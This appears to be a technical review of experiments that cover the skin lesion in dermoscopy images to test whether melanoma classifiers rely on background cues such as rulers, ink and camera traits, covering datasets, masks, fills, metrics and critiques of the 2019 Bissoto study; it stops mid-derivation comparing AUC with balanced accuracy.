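# Masking the lesion to test whether dermoscopy classifiers rely on non-lesion cues: methods, controls and how to read the results

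## Dermoscopy, lesion classifiers and the problem of shortcuts

Dermoscopy classifiers are neural networks that take a close-up photograph of a skin lesion and return a diagnosis, most often whether the lesion is melanoma or benign. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the field's main competitions, reports that by 2018 the leading algorithms consistently outperformed clinicians in studies where both judged the same images.

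The photographs also contain healthy skin, hair, rulers and pen marks, any of which may correlate with one diagnosis in a particular collection of images. One way to test whether this matters is to cover the lesion and measure how well a network can still predict the label. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which networks still scored well above chance. The implications of that result are less clear and depend on details of the images, the networks and the scores.

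### What a dermoscopic image shows

An ordinary photograph of skin mostly records light reflected from the surface. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own light that removes this reflection, using either a layer of liquid or gel between lens and skin or crossed polarising filters, so that structures below the surface become visible. The technique takes skill. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Mirikharaji, Abhishek and colleagues, 2022) cites diagnostic accuracies from 24% to 77%, depending on the clinician's expertise, and adds that dermoscopy may even make inexperienced dermatologists less accurate. A biopsy remains the reference standard.

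Most of these images show a melanoma, a nevus (an ordinary mole) or a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless warty growth). Two sets of rules help doctors pick out the melanomas.

- The ABCDE criteria are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour, diameter (above about 6 mm is suspicious) and evolution, meaning change over time.
- The 7-point checklist gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots or globules, and signs of regression; a total above a threshold suggests melanoma.

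Every item on both lists is a property of the lesion or its edge, except evolution, which a single photograph cannot show. Dermatologists also use other information to make a diagnosis, such as the patient's age, the lesion's place on the body and what the patient's other moles look like. The skin around a lesion may reveal a few of these facts.

### How a network learns the labels

Researchers usually build a lesion classifier from a network already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They do this because dermoscopic datasets are small by comparison and the pretrained network already has layers that respond to edges, textures and colours. They replace its last layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then continue training the network on skin images, a step called fine-tuning.

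Bissoto and colleagues trained a network called Inception-v4. They shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels, trained for 60 passes through the data, and randomly flipped, rotated, cropped and recoloured the images to keep the network from memorising them. Researchers can choose how much of the network to adjust. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, froze the feature-extracting layers of an older network, VGG16, and adjusted only the final classification layers.

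Training needs a number to push down. A common one is cross-entropy. With n images, where yᵢ is 1 if image xᵢ shows a melanoma and 0 if it does not, and p(xᵢ) is the network's estimated probability of melanoma, it is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is the whole photograph. The formula does not refer to the lesion, so it treats a ruler at the edge of the frame the same as a blue-whitish veil if both lower L by the same amount.

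### The datasets

Nearly all of the research draws on two sources. The larger is the ISIC Archive, which collects images from clinics around the world. It has grown quickly, and *IMA++* (2025) reports that it holds over 1.2 million images, including more than 120,000 public dermoscopic ones. Researchers almost always use the subsets that ISIC released for its yearly challenges rather than the whole Archive.

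The 2018 challenge had two separate training sets (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*). The tasks on outlining lesions and their features came with 2,594 images, each with a segmentation mask, a black-and-white map of which pixels belong to the lesion. The classification task came with 10,015 different images, the HAM10000 dataset. These were collected over 20 years from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). Two thirds are nevi (6,705), 1,113 are melanomas, and the rest fall into five smaller classes. Some lesions appear in more than one photograph.

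For 2019, ISIC merged HAM10000 with images from Barcelona and New York to reach 25,331 training images in eight classes, with nevi making up about half of the images. The 2020 set is larger and much more imbalanced. In *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021) report 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, with only 584 melanomas.

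The other source is the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection released on CD-ROM in 2000. It has about a thousand cases, with the 7-point criteria recorded for each. Bissoto and colleagues kept only the melanomas (252), nevi (575) and seborrheic keratoses (45), with one image per case, for a total of 872 images. The counts for each diagnosis come from Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*.

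| Set | Labelled images | Melanoma | Segmentation masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018, outlining tasks | 2,594 | about 20% | Yes |
| HAM10000 (ISIC 2018, classification) | 10,015 | 11% | Yes, added in 2020 |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | 18% | Not part of the challenge |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | 1.8% | Not part of the challenge |
| Atlas, three-class subset | 872 | 29% | No |

Melanomas are far rarer relative to nevi in the general population than in any of these datasets. Experimenters need masks to know where the lesion is before covering it. Bissoto and colleagues had to generate masks for the Atlas with a separate network.

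### Shortcuts and artefacts

A non-lesion cue is anything in the image outside the lesion that helps to predict the label. Some of these cues make medical sense. Tschandl and colleagues point out that actinic keratoses, growths caused by sunlight, usually sit in badly sun-damaged skin, and a dermatologist could reasonably take that skin into account. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has no dependable link to the disease, so it can fail on images from elsewhere. An artefact is a visible trace of how someone took the picture. Artefacts are likely shortcuts, but an artefact that appears equally often with every diagnosis doesn't help a network predict the label.

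The clearest case is the colour patch, a coloured sticker on the patient's skin. Among the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so the rule "patch means benign" has no exceptions in that collection. The absence of a patch also makes malignancy more likely. Malignant lesions make up 19.5% of the images without a patch, compared with 11.5% of all the images. If a clinic put a patch next to a melanoma, the rule would label the melanoma benign, which is a dangerous error.

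Researchers usually suspect seven artefacts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) listed them in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* and marked each one by hand in the 2,594 ISIC images and the 872 Atlas images. Each artefact could become tied to a diagnosis in a different way, and most of the explanations for how this happens are plausible rather than established.

- Dark corners appear when the round view of the dermatoscope does not fill the frame, which depends on the device, the zoom and later cropping. Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024), in *BCN20000*, found a dark frame in about 20% of their Barcelona images. If a hospital that sees many cancers also has such a device, dark corners will go with cancer.
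- Hair varies with body site and sex, and so does melanoma. In the ISIC 2020 set, 4% of head and neck images show a melanoma, against about 1.5% for the torso and the legs.
- Gel borders, the visible edge of the fluid under the lens, occur only where the clinic uses fluid. They can therefore identify a clinic or a device, and through it that clinic's mix of patients.
- Gel bubbles have the same origin, but curators also affect how often they appear. Tschandl and colleagues threw out images in which bubbles obstructed the view, and a dataset with looser standards would keep them.
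- Rulers are likelier next to a lesion that worried somebody enough to measure it.
- Ink often comes from a surgeon's pen, marking what to cut out.
- Colour patches probably come from particular clinics or studies. If those contributed only benign lesions, the pattern that Nauta and colleagues found would follow.

Every melanoma in the ISIC 2020 set has a laboratory diagnosis, but doctors never biopsied 31,118 of the benign lesions. Among the 2,008 biopsied lesions, 29% were melanomas, compared with 1.8% in the whole set. Any mark that distinguishes lesions selected for biopsy would therefore greatly help a network predict melanoma, even though the mark reflects a doctor's suspicion and not the disease itself.

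The list of seven may also miss the most important cues. Bissoto, Valle and Avila found only modest correlations between single artefacts and malignancy, and thought that classifiers probably rely heavily on subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. In HAM10000, for example, one part of the dataset comes from a camera system that the Vienna hospital used to monitor patients with many moles, and has 24 melanomas in 3,954 images (0.6%). Another part, from the same hospital's general image database, has 680 in 3,363 (20%). A network that could tell the two sources apart, for instance by sharpness or colour rendering, could make a decent guess at the label without using anything about the lesion.

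### How to score a classifier

Suppose a test set has 20 melanomas and 80 nevi, and a classifier flags every image to which it gives a melanoma probability above some threshold. The counts form a confusion matrix (the numbers here are invented):

| | Flagged as melanoma | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 melanomas | 14 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) |
| 80 nevi | 12 false positives (FP) | 68 true negatives (TN) |

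Four of the common scores come straight from these cells.

- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are melanomas: TP / (TP + FP) = 14/26 ≈ 0.54.
- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 14/20 = 0.70.
- Specificity is the share of nevi that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 68/80 = 0.85.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 28/46 ≈ 0.61.

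Accuracy is 82% in this example, but calling every lesion a nevus would score 80%. The same strategy would be right 98% of the time on the ISIC 2020 set. Codella and colleagues switched the 2018 challenge to balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, to reduce the influence of class proportions. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity. It is 0.775 in this example and 0.5 for calling every lesion a nevus.

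All of these scores depend on where the threshold sits. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against 1 − specificity as the threshold moves through every possible value, and the area beneath it has a simple meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign image. With scores s, P melanomas and N benign images,

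AUC = (number of pairs with s(melanoma) > s(benign) + half the number of ties) / (P × N)

The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the classifier orders 1,280 of them correctly, if there are no ties. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers report AUC as a percentage.

AUC needs only a ranking, so it also works for scores that don't come from a network. Bissoto and colleagues calculated it for the 7-point checklist totals recorded in the Atlas and got 0.917, which they attributed to the editors having picked clear teaching examples. However, Kawahara and Hamarneh note that a model can rank images well and still make wrong decisions at the threshold it uses.

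### Why cover the lesion

Bissoto and colleagues describe the covering test as a counterfactual experiment in which researchers destroy the information that ought to matter and measure how far performance drops. For example, a researcher might hide the lesion in every image, train a network on what is left and test it on covered images of other lesions. If the remaining pixels had no connection with the diagnosis, the network could only rank the test images at random, and its AUC would be 0.5, apart from sampling error. An AUC reliably above 0.5 means that something still in the image predicts the label.

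The argument is sound if the cover hides the lesion, but it doesn't show which cue the classifier uses. The cue could be a ruler, sun-damaged skin that a dermatologist would also notice, or the signature of a particular camera. It could even be the cover, because a black rectangle that just fits over a large lesion is also large, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions.

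## How the lesion is covered

Researchers usually cover a lesion in five steps:

1. Get a segmentation mask, either from a person who outlined the lesion or from a network that predicts the outline.
2. Optionally widen the mask by a few pixels, in case the outline is too tight.
3. Choose the shape of the cover, which can follow the outline or be a rectangle around it.
4. Replace every pixel under the cover with a fill, such as black.
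5. For a retraining test, do exactly the same to the training and test images.

A mistake along the way can leave part of the lesion visible or add a new clue to the image.

### Where the masks come from

*IMA++* describes three ways of making the ISIC challenge masks. Some annotators clicked points around the border, and software joined them into a polygon. Others clicked inside the lesion and let a flood-fill algorithm spread outwards through similar pixels, adjusting its settings until the result looked right. From 2018, a fully automatic algorithm made some of the masks, and an expert only had to review and accept them. *Handling Inter-Annotator Agreement for Automated Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Ribeiro, Avila and Valle, 2019) shows that polygons have smooth edges, flood-fill masks have very irregular ones, and automatic masks look pixelated. A silhouette cover copies the mask's edge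 into the image, so its outline partly reflects how the mask was made.

*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026) reports that a neural network drew the outlines for the HAM10000 masks most people now use, and a dermatologist corrected them with a free-hand selection tool. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls these masks semi-automatic and warns against treating them as expert-drawn.

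A newer set for the 2018 images, ViDIR Group's *ISIC 2018 Novice Segmentation masks*, contains 11,720 masks that a network generated and people corrected. ViDIR Group reports that some masks spill onto the surrounding skin, some have spiky edges, and some small lesions near the edge of the frame have no mask. Those lesions would stay uncovered. The mask for one image, ISIC_0035068, is deliberately empty, so a script that applies it without checking will leave the whole lesion visible. Empty masks also occur by accident, and *IMA++* reports 59 of them in the raw ISIC data.

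Bissoto and colleagues generated masks for the Atlas with the network SegAN, which came fourth in the segmentation task of the 2018 ISIC challenge.

### How accurate the masks are

Researchers compare two masks A and B by their overlap, usually with one of these measures:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Dice and Jaccard are both 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap; in between, Dice is always higher. As a rough guide, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017), the report on that year's ISIC challenge, describes masks with a Jaccard of 0.8 or more as looking correct, and those at 0.7 or below as debatable.

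Human annotators don't reliably reach 0.8 when compared with each other. Codella and colleagues cite an average Jaccard of 0.786 between three experts on 100 images. Agreement is lower in *IMA++*, with a mean Jaccard of 0.683 and a mean Dice of 0.781 across 2,394 images with at least two masks each. In 236 of those images the mean Dice is below 0.5, and in 23 the annotators outlined completely different parts of the picture.

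Networks also produce some masks that are much worse than their average. The five best entries in the 2018 challenge had an average Jaccard of about 0.84, higher than the experts' agreement with each other. But Codella and colleagues counted a mask as a failure if its Jaccard was below 0.65, and these five entries failed on 8% to 9% of images overall and on 20% to 31% of seborrheic keratoses. The fourth-placed entry failed on 9% of melanomas, 7% of nevi and 21% of seborrheic keratoses. At those rates, about 70 of the 872 Atlas lesions would have a bad mask. The number could well be higher, since the Atlas images come from different hospitals and an older collection.

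These scores don't show whether a mask is too small or too large, which matters most when the mask is used to cover the lesion. For a lesion of 10,000 pixels, a mask of 8,000 pixels lying entirely inside it and a mask of 12,500 pixels enclosing it both have a Jaccard of 0.8, but the first leaves 2,000 pixels of pigment exposed and the second leaves none. The share of lesion pixels that fall outside the mask would be a more useful measure. *IMA++* cites earlier studies in which expert dermatologists favoured tighter outlines, which are more likely to leave pigment exposed.

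The errors may also depend on the diagnosis. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) found that annotators agreed less on malignant lesions (mean Dice 0.753) than on benign ones (0.791), probably because malignant lesions have less regular, less distinct borders. The study measured disagreement, not exposed pigment, but if outlines are less reliable around melanomas, slivers of lesion will probably show there more often. A network could learn to associate a brown rim around the cover with cancer, and so score above chance on images that supposedly contain no lesion.

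### Widening the mask

Dilation widens the mask by adding every pixel within a set distance of its edge, which helps cover parts of the lesion that the outline missed. The right distance depends on how inaccurate the outline might be. *IMA++* measures the gap between pairs of outlines of the same lesion as a share of the image diagonal. For the median pair, the average gap is 1.7%, and 95% of points have a gap of 4.1% or less. On a 299 × 299 image, these distances are about 7 and 17 pixels.

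The cost is lost skin. For a circular lesion 120 pixels across, in an image of that size:

| Widening | Share of image covered | Share of background lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 0% |
| 7 pixels | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| 17 pixels | 20.8% | 9.4% |

Widening the cover also hides the ring of skin right next to the lesion, where redness or small vessels could carry diagnostic information. If a network's score drops as the cover widens, the cause could be the loss of leftover pigment or of this ring, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Widening doesn't correct a mask that is in the wrong place. Bissoto and colleagues describe no widening step, so their silhouette and box covers are only as reliable as the masks they are based on.

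Shrinking the photograph before covering the lesion can also expose pigment, because pixels at the border become a blend of lesion and skin, and some of these pixels can fall outside the mask. Covering the lesion at full resolution and shrinking the photograph afterwards avoids this.

### Three shapes of cover

Bissoto and colleagues designed their three covers to remove the ABCDE features in stages. The silhouette cover blacks out the pixels inside the mask. The box cover is the smallest upright rectangle that contains the lesion. The large-box cover is at least 250 × 250 pixels on a 299 × 299 image and sits over the lesion's centre.

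| | Silhouette cover | Box cover | Large-box cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Border shape | Survives | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Size | Survives | Survives as width and height | Destroyed, except for very large lesions |
| Position | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Surrounding skin | All of it | All but the corners of the box | Only the outer part of the image |

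"Destroyed" assumes a perfect mask. What survives can predict the label by itself, which is a problem for interpreting any of these covers.

A box hides some skin along with the lesion. For a circular lesion, about 21% of the box is skin, in the four corners. For a long, thin lesion lying diagonally, skin can fill most of the box. The box also depends on only four points of the mask, the ones furthest left, right, up and down, so a stray hair that the segmentation network mistook for lesion can make the box much larger. This may be why boxes did slightly worse than other simplifications when Ribeiro and colleagues simplified masks to see if annotators would agree more. Smoothing the edges helped, as did replacing each mask with its convex hull (the tightest shape around it without dents).

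The large box hides 250² = 62,500 of the image's 299² = 89,401 pixels, or 69.9%. When the lesion is in the middle, a frame 24.5 pixels wide remains on every side. If the lesion is further off-centre than that, part of the square runs past the edge of the image and hides nothing. For a lesion dx pixels from the centre horizontally and dy vertically, the share hidden is

(250 − max(0, dx − 24.5)) × (250 − max(0, dy − 24.5)) / 89,401

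A shift of 50 pixels to one side gives 62.8%, and a shift of 50 pixels both sideways and down gives 56.4%. The "70%" in the cover's original name, Bbox70, is therefore the figure for a roughly central lesion of ordinary size.

Random cropping also changes how much of the image is black. Bissoto and colleagues cropped each image to between 75% and 100% of its area and enlarged the crop to full size. If the cover was already in place, a 75% crop that contained the whole square would be 93% black.

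The large box is also the least affected by inaccurate masks. A lesion 120 pixels across, in the centre of the square, has a 65-pixel margin on each side, far more than the usual disagreement between annotators. But the margin shrinks as lesions grow, and a lesion whose own box is larger than the square is covered only by that box, with no margin. Since melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, they probably have the least margin.

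An average-sized cover in the middle of every image would not adequately replace lesion masks. Pınar and colleagues compared a fixed central disc, sized from the mean lesion area, with all 10,015 HAM10000 masks and found an average Jaccard index of only 0.49.

### What to fill it with

Black is the simplest fill and the one Bissoto and colleagues used, but the network receives it as an extreme value. Before an image enters the network, their code subtracts the average ImageNet colour and divides by the standard deviation. With the standard constants, black becomes about −2.1 in the red channel, −2.0 in green and −1.8 in blue, while white becomes about 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. These are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take in each channel, and both fills create a hard edge against the skin.

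Black has a further drawback, because dark shapes are common in dermoscopy. Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined which images a network trained on unmodified photographs treated as similar. They found that it responded to oval silhouettes, whether these came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the borders of large lesions. Such a network could easily respond to a black silhouette cover as it would to a dark lesion. White avoids this problem, but a large, uniform white area is just as unnatural. Donde used white for the opposite operation, hiding the background and keeping the lesion.

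Blur looks more natural but hides less. It removes fine structure such as the pigment network but keeps the lesion's average colour, rough size and position. Bissoto, Valle and Avila warn that blurring part of a skin image may have little or no effect on a network's performance, while a solid colour may add an unknown pattern that disrupts its predictions. Blur can help test whether a network needs fine texture, but a good score on blurred lesions is very weak evidence that the network uses the background.

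A researcher can also fill the hole with the matching part of the average training image, made by averaging all the training photographs pixel by pixel. Bissoto, Valle and Avila replaced backgrounds this way because they wanted to disturb the network less than a constant colour would. They used the training-set average for the test images too, so no information from the test set got into the fill. Most lesions are near the middle of the frame, so the average image probably has a faint, dark smudge there, and using it as a cover would replace the real lesion with a generic one. The smudge is the same for every patient, so it can't reveal the diagnosis, but the edge of the cover would still show wherever the patient's skin is lighter or darker than average.

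The most natural-looking fill is inpainting, in which software generates skin to match the surroundings. Researchers already use it to remove hairs. Pınar and colleagues detect hairs as thin dark lines and fill them with Telea's method, which works inwards from the edge of a gap and estimates each pixel from known ones nearby, in their case within 6 pixels. A hair is a few pixels wide, but a lesion may be more than a hundred, so the same method would leave a smooth smear in the middle. It would also worsen the problem of a tight mask, because any pigment left at the edge would spread into the hole. A generative network could produce more convincing skin, but one trained on ordinary dermoscopic images might produce a new lesion, because nearly all of those images contain one.

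So no fill is neutral. A network can adapt to the fill in a retraining test, where every training image contains the same kind, but not when it has been trained only on unmodified photographs.

The same procedure can produce covers of different quality in training and test images. When Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, people had drawn or approved the masks for the training images, while SegAN had predicted those for the test images. Silhouette covers made from these masks would have different edges and different mistakes in the two sets.

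### An early variant with thresholded masks

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, thought that rectangles threw away too much, because a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis. They made shape-preserving masks for HAM10000 without a segmentation network. They converted each photograph to greyscale and applied Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones. Then they used an operation called opening to remove small specks and hairs, and dilation to include some of the skin around the lesion. By varying the strength of the two operations they produced 15 sets of masks. They fine-tuned VGG16 to label each image benign or malignant, and reported its accuracy for nine runs:

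| Input | Dilation and opening settings | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | None | 82.2% |
| Mask only | 10 and 10; 15 and 15; 10 and 5; 50 and 80 | 80.88% in all four |
| Mask combined with image | 10 and 10 | 80.88% |
| Mask combined with image | 15 and 15 | 81.7% |
| Mask combined with image | 10 and 5 | 80.06% |
| Mask combined with image | 50 and 80 | 80.88% |

Trivedi and colleagues took the similar scores as confirmation of what Bissoto and colleagues had found, but the masked networks may instead have called every lesion benign. If melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses count as malignant, 8,061 of the 10,015 HAM10000 images are benign, or 80.5%. A network that called every lesion benign would score about that much, and 80.88% is well within what a random test split could produce. It is hard to explain otherwise why six of the eight masked runs match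 to two decimal places. One setting was so severe that opening would have erased many smaller lesions from the mask entirely, yet even that made no difference to the score. The baseline network, which used unmodified images, scored only 1.3 percentage points higher, so it may not have learned much either.

It is also unclear what the combined images showed. The results caption describes masks that cover the lesion, but the stated aim was to use the lesion and the skin immediately around it, which would mean masking everything else.

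The masks also had problems. Otsu's method needs a clear difference in brightness between lesion and skin, and Trivedi and colleagues show faint lesions where it captured the rim but missed the interior, and one where it failed completely. A ring-shaped mask would leave the middle of the lesion visible. Pınar and colleagues later tested how well Otsu's method locates lesions by using it to draw the starting box for MedSAM, a segmentation network that requires the target area to be marked. The resulting masks had a Dice score of 0.773, compared with 0.955 when the boxes came from the reference masks.

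Trivedi and colleagues report only accuracy for the masked runs. Without a confusion matrix, readers can't tell whether VGG16 classified any lesion as malignant in those runs, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against reliance on non-lesion cues.

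## Training and testing on covered images: the 2019 experiment

The retraining test in dermoscopy goes back to a paper that Bissoto and colleagues presented at ISIC's 2019 workshop. It won the workshop's best paper award, according to Bissoto and Avila's *Improving Skin Lesion Analysis with Generative Adversarial Networks*. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) credits the experiment with discovering a possible bias in skin lesion datasets, but says it did not identify the source. The 2019 paper also has a less well-known second half, in which the researchers gave the network extra medical information to see if its scores would rise.

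### Design

Bissoto and colleagues ran the covering test in three settings.

- Within ISIC, they trained on a random 70% of the 2,594 images (about 1,816) and tested on the remaining 778 or so. They repeated this with ten different splits.
- Within the Atlas, they did the same with its 872 images, which gives about 610 for training and 262 for testing. The Atlas grades each case as low, medium or high in diagnostic difficulty, and they split each grade 70/30 separately.
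- Across datasets, they trained on all 2,594 ISIC images and tested on all 872 Atlas images, ten times.

In each setting, the 2019 experiment used separate Inception-v4 networks for unmodified images, silhouette covers, box covers and large-box covers, and tested each network on the same kind of image it was trained on. All four versions used the same ten splits, so a lucky split could not favour one version.

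They also used the same training settings throughout, with batches of 32 images and a learning rate that dropped from 0.001 to 0.0001 after the 25th pass. They had too few images to set some aside as a validation set for choosing settings or deciding when to stop, so they tested each network as it was after the 60th pass. This avoids a common source of inflated scores, picking the pass that does best on the test images. It also means that nobody tuned the networks for covered images, and better-tuned ones might have scored higher.

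At test time, the researchers ran the network on 50 copies of each image, randomly altered as in training, and averaged the 50 predictions. Averaging made the result depend less on any one crop.

### Scores with the lesion covered

The 2019 paper shows its results in charts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila later printed the averages for two of the three settings, with the spread over ten runs:

| AUC (%) | Unmodified | Silhouette cover | Box cover | Large-box cover |
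|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on ISIC | 86.3 ± 1.6 | 77.3 ± 1.6 | 77.1 ± 1.8 | 71.1 ± 1.6 |
| Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 72.3 ± 1.1 | 71.3 ± 1.8 | 71.5 ± 0.7 |

Within ISIC, classifiers scored 86% on the unmodified images and 71% on the large-box images. Guessing would give 50%, so the large-box score kept more than half of the margin over guessing.

The ± figures understate the uncertainty in the second row. All ten of those runs used the same training and test images, so their spread reflects only the randomness of training, not the choice of lesions. By a standard approximation, an AUC near 71% on 252 melanomas and 620 benign lesions has a standard error of about 2 points. The large-box score is roughly ten standard errors above chance, too far to be explained by luck. But the gaps between the three covers on the Atlas are at most 1 point, which is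 too small to interpret.

Other papers give figures for this experiment that don't match the table. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2020), in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, give 0.74 for images with 70% hidden and 0.88 for full images, and attribute both to ISIC. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* gives "above 73%" for silhouette covers, ten points below the figure for the original images. These figures may come from the runs within the Atlas, whose averages the table leaves out.

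### Easy and difficult cases

For the Atlas, Bissoto and colleagues also broke the scores down by diagnostic difficulty. On low- and medium-difficulty lesions, the scores fell as the covers removed more information. On high-difficulty lesions, the scores started lower but hardly changed with the covers, and they stayed well above chance.

The researchers concluded that the network had failed to learn the medical patterns in difficult lesions and was probably exploiting traces of how the pictures were taken, even when the lesion was visible. This would be an important finding because it concerns a network trained on ordinary photographs. However, two networks can reach the same score in different ways, and the one that saw the lesion might have used its faint features while the other used the background.

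The groups are also small. If the three grades were equally common, each test split would have about 87 high-difficulty images, including about 25 melanomas. A modest drop could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

### The blank-image check

As a sanity check, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on images in which every pixel was zero. The AUC was 50%.

A correct program has to produce this result, because identical images all get the same score and every pair is a tie. A different number would have revealed a mistake, such as labels reaching the network by some other route. The check also confirms that the imbalance between melanomas and benign lesions doesn't raise the AUC, although it would raise accuracy.

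But a completely black image has no visible cover, so we can't tell from this check whether the network got its 71% from the skin around the black square or from the square itself. Black covers on a blank background of another colour would have tested that.

### Adding medical information

In the second half of the study, Bissoto and colleagues asked whether networks could make use of the features that dermatologists look for. The ISIC images they used come with maps of five such features, called dermoscopic attributes: pigment network, negative network, streaks, milia-like cysts and globules. They trained on three new versions of the images, with the same ISIC splits and settings as before:

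- A greyscale map with no photograph, in which healthy skin, plain lesion and each of the five attributes had its own shade of grey, scored 72.7%.
- The original colours of the areas marked as attributes, with the rest of the photograph hidden, scored 74.4%.
- The full photograph with the greyscale map added as a fourth channel, next to red, green and blue, scored 84.4%.

None of them beat the 86.3% for the plain photograph. More surprisingly, the first two showed the network where the medically important structures were, yet did worse than the silhouette and box covers, which both scored about 77% with the lesion blacked out and the surrounding skin visible.

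The greyscale map shows the outline of the lesion, as a silhouette cover does. So if both networks used the outline equally well, the real skin in the silhouette images must have helped more than the five attributes did. This is some of the better evidence in the paper that the background contains useful information. It isn't conclusive, because Inception-v4 was first trained on everyday photographs, which look nothing like flat grey shapes, and it may have handled the maps badly.

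The maps are also weaker evidence about lesions than they seem. They show where a pigment network is but not whether it is typical or atypical, and only an atypical one earns points on the 7-point checklist. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of detail may have lowered the scores. The attributes are also hard to locate. Bissoto, Valle and Avila note that the best entry in the 2018 challenge to outline them reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.3.

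The fourth channel mostly repeats what the photograph already contains, so even a network that used lesion features well might gain little from it. Adding it also required an extra layer at the front of the pretrained network, which may explain the small drop from 86.3% to 84.4%.

### What the researchers concluded

Because the networks did well without medical information and didn't improve when given more of it, Bissoto and colleagues thought the datasets probably contain misleading correlations and may also lack some useful ones. They believed that a network that can classify lesions from the skin alone "strongly relies on patterns introduced during image acquisition". The effect persisted when they trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so they suggested that the two datasets might share a bias. They left its exact causes to future work.

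They considered that the edges of the images might contain real medical information, but called this unlikely because the standard diagnostic rules don't use anything found there. This argument is weak because those rules describe only the lesion, so they would leave out the surrounding skin even if it held useful signs such as sun damage.

The abstract describes the large-box images as ones "where no information about the lesion remains". This is too strong, because the images still reveal each lesion's position and the size of very large lesions.

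The researchers also inferred more than the test measured. Each score for covered images came from a new network trained only on images with the lesion hidden. The scores therefore show that the remaining pixels can predict the label, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses them.

### The comparison with dermatologists

The most quoted claim from the experiment is that a network outperformed dermatologists without seeing the lesion, which the dermatologists could see. In their workshop talk, Bissoto and colleagues showed both results on one slide, with 71% AUC for the network on large-box images and 67% for 157 dermatologists, both on the ISIC Archive.

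The 67% comes from Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*. They sent doctors at 12 university hospitals an online questionnaire with 100 dermoscopic images (20 melanomas and 80 nevi) drawn at random from the ISIC Archive. For each image, the doctors chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. On average, they caught 74.1% of the melanomas and left 60.0% of the nevi alone.

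The doctors and the network judged different images, which alone could account for a gap of 4 points. In the same study, Brinker and colleagues gave a second questionnaire to 145 dermatologists, with 100 ordinary photographs instead of dermoscopic ones, and the score rose from 67% to 77%. Dermoscopy normally helps doctors, so Brinker and colleagues concluded that performance depends largely on which images are in the test. In the dermoscopic set, 29 of the 80 nevi had looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

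The network had trained on about 1,800 labelled images from the collection that supplied its test set, so it could learn the quirks of that collection. The doctors had no such practice, and nobody told them what share of the images were melanomas. Their task also differed from the network's because they were deciding what to do about a lesion, and a careful doctor will biopsy some that are probably benign. More than half (56%) of the doctors were junior physicians still training in dermatology.

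The two percentages don't even measure the same thing. The doctors gave yes-or-no answers, which don't rank the images, so Brinker and colleagues took the average of sensitivity and specificity: (74.1 + 60.0) / 2 ≈ 67.1. This is balanced accuracy at a single threshold, whereas the network's 71.1% covers every threshold. To convert between them, suppose that the scores for melanomas and benign lesions form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

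AUC = Φ(d / √2)

best balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

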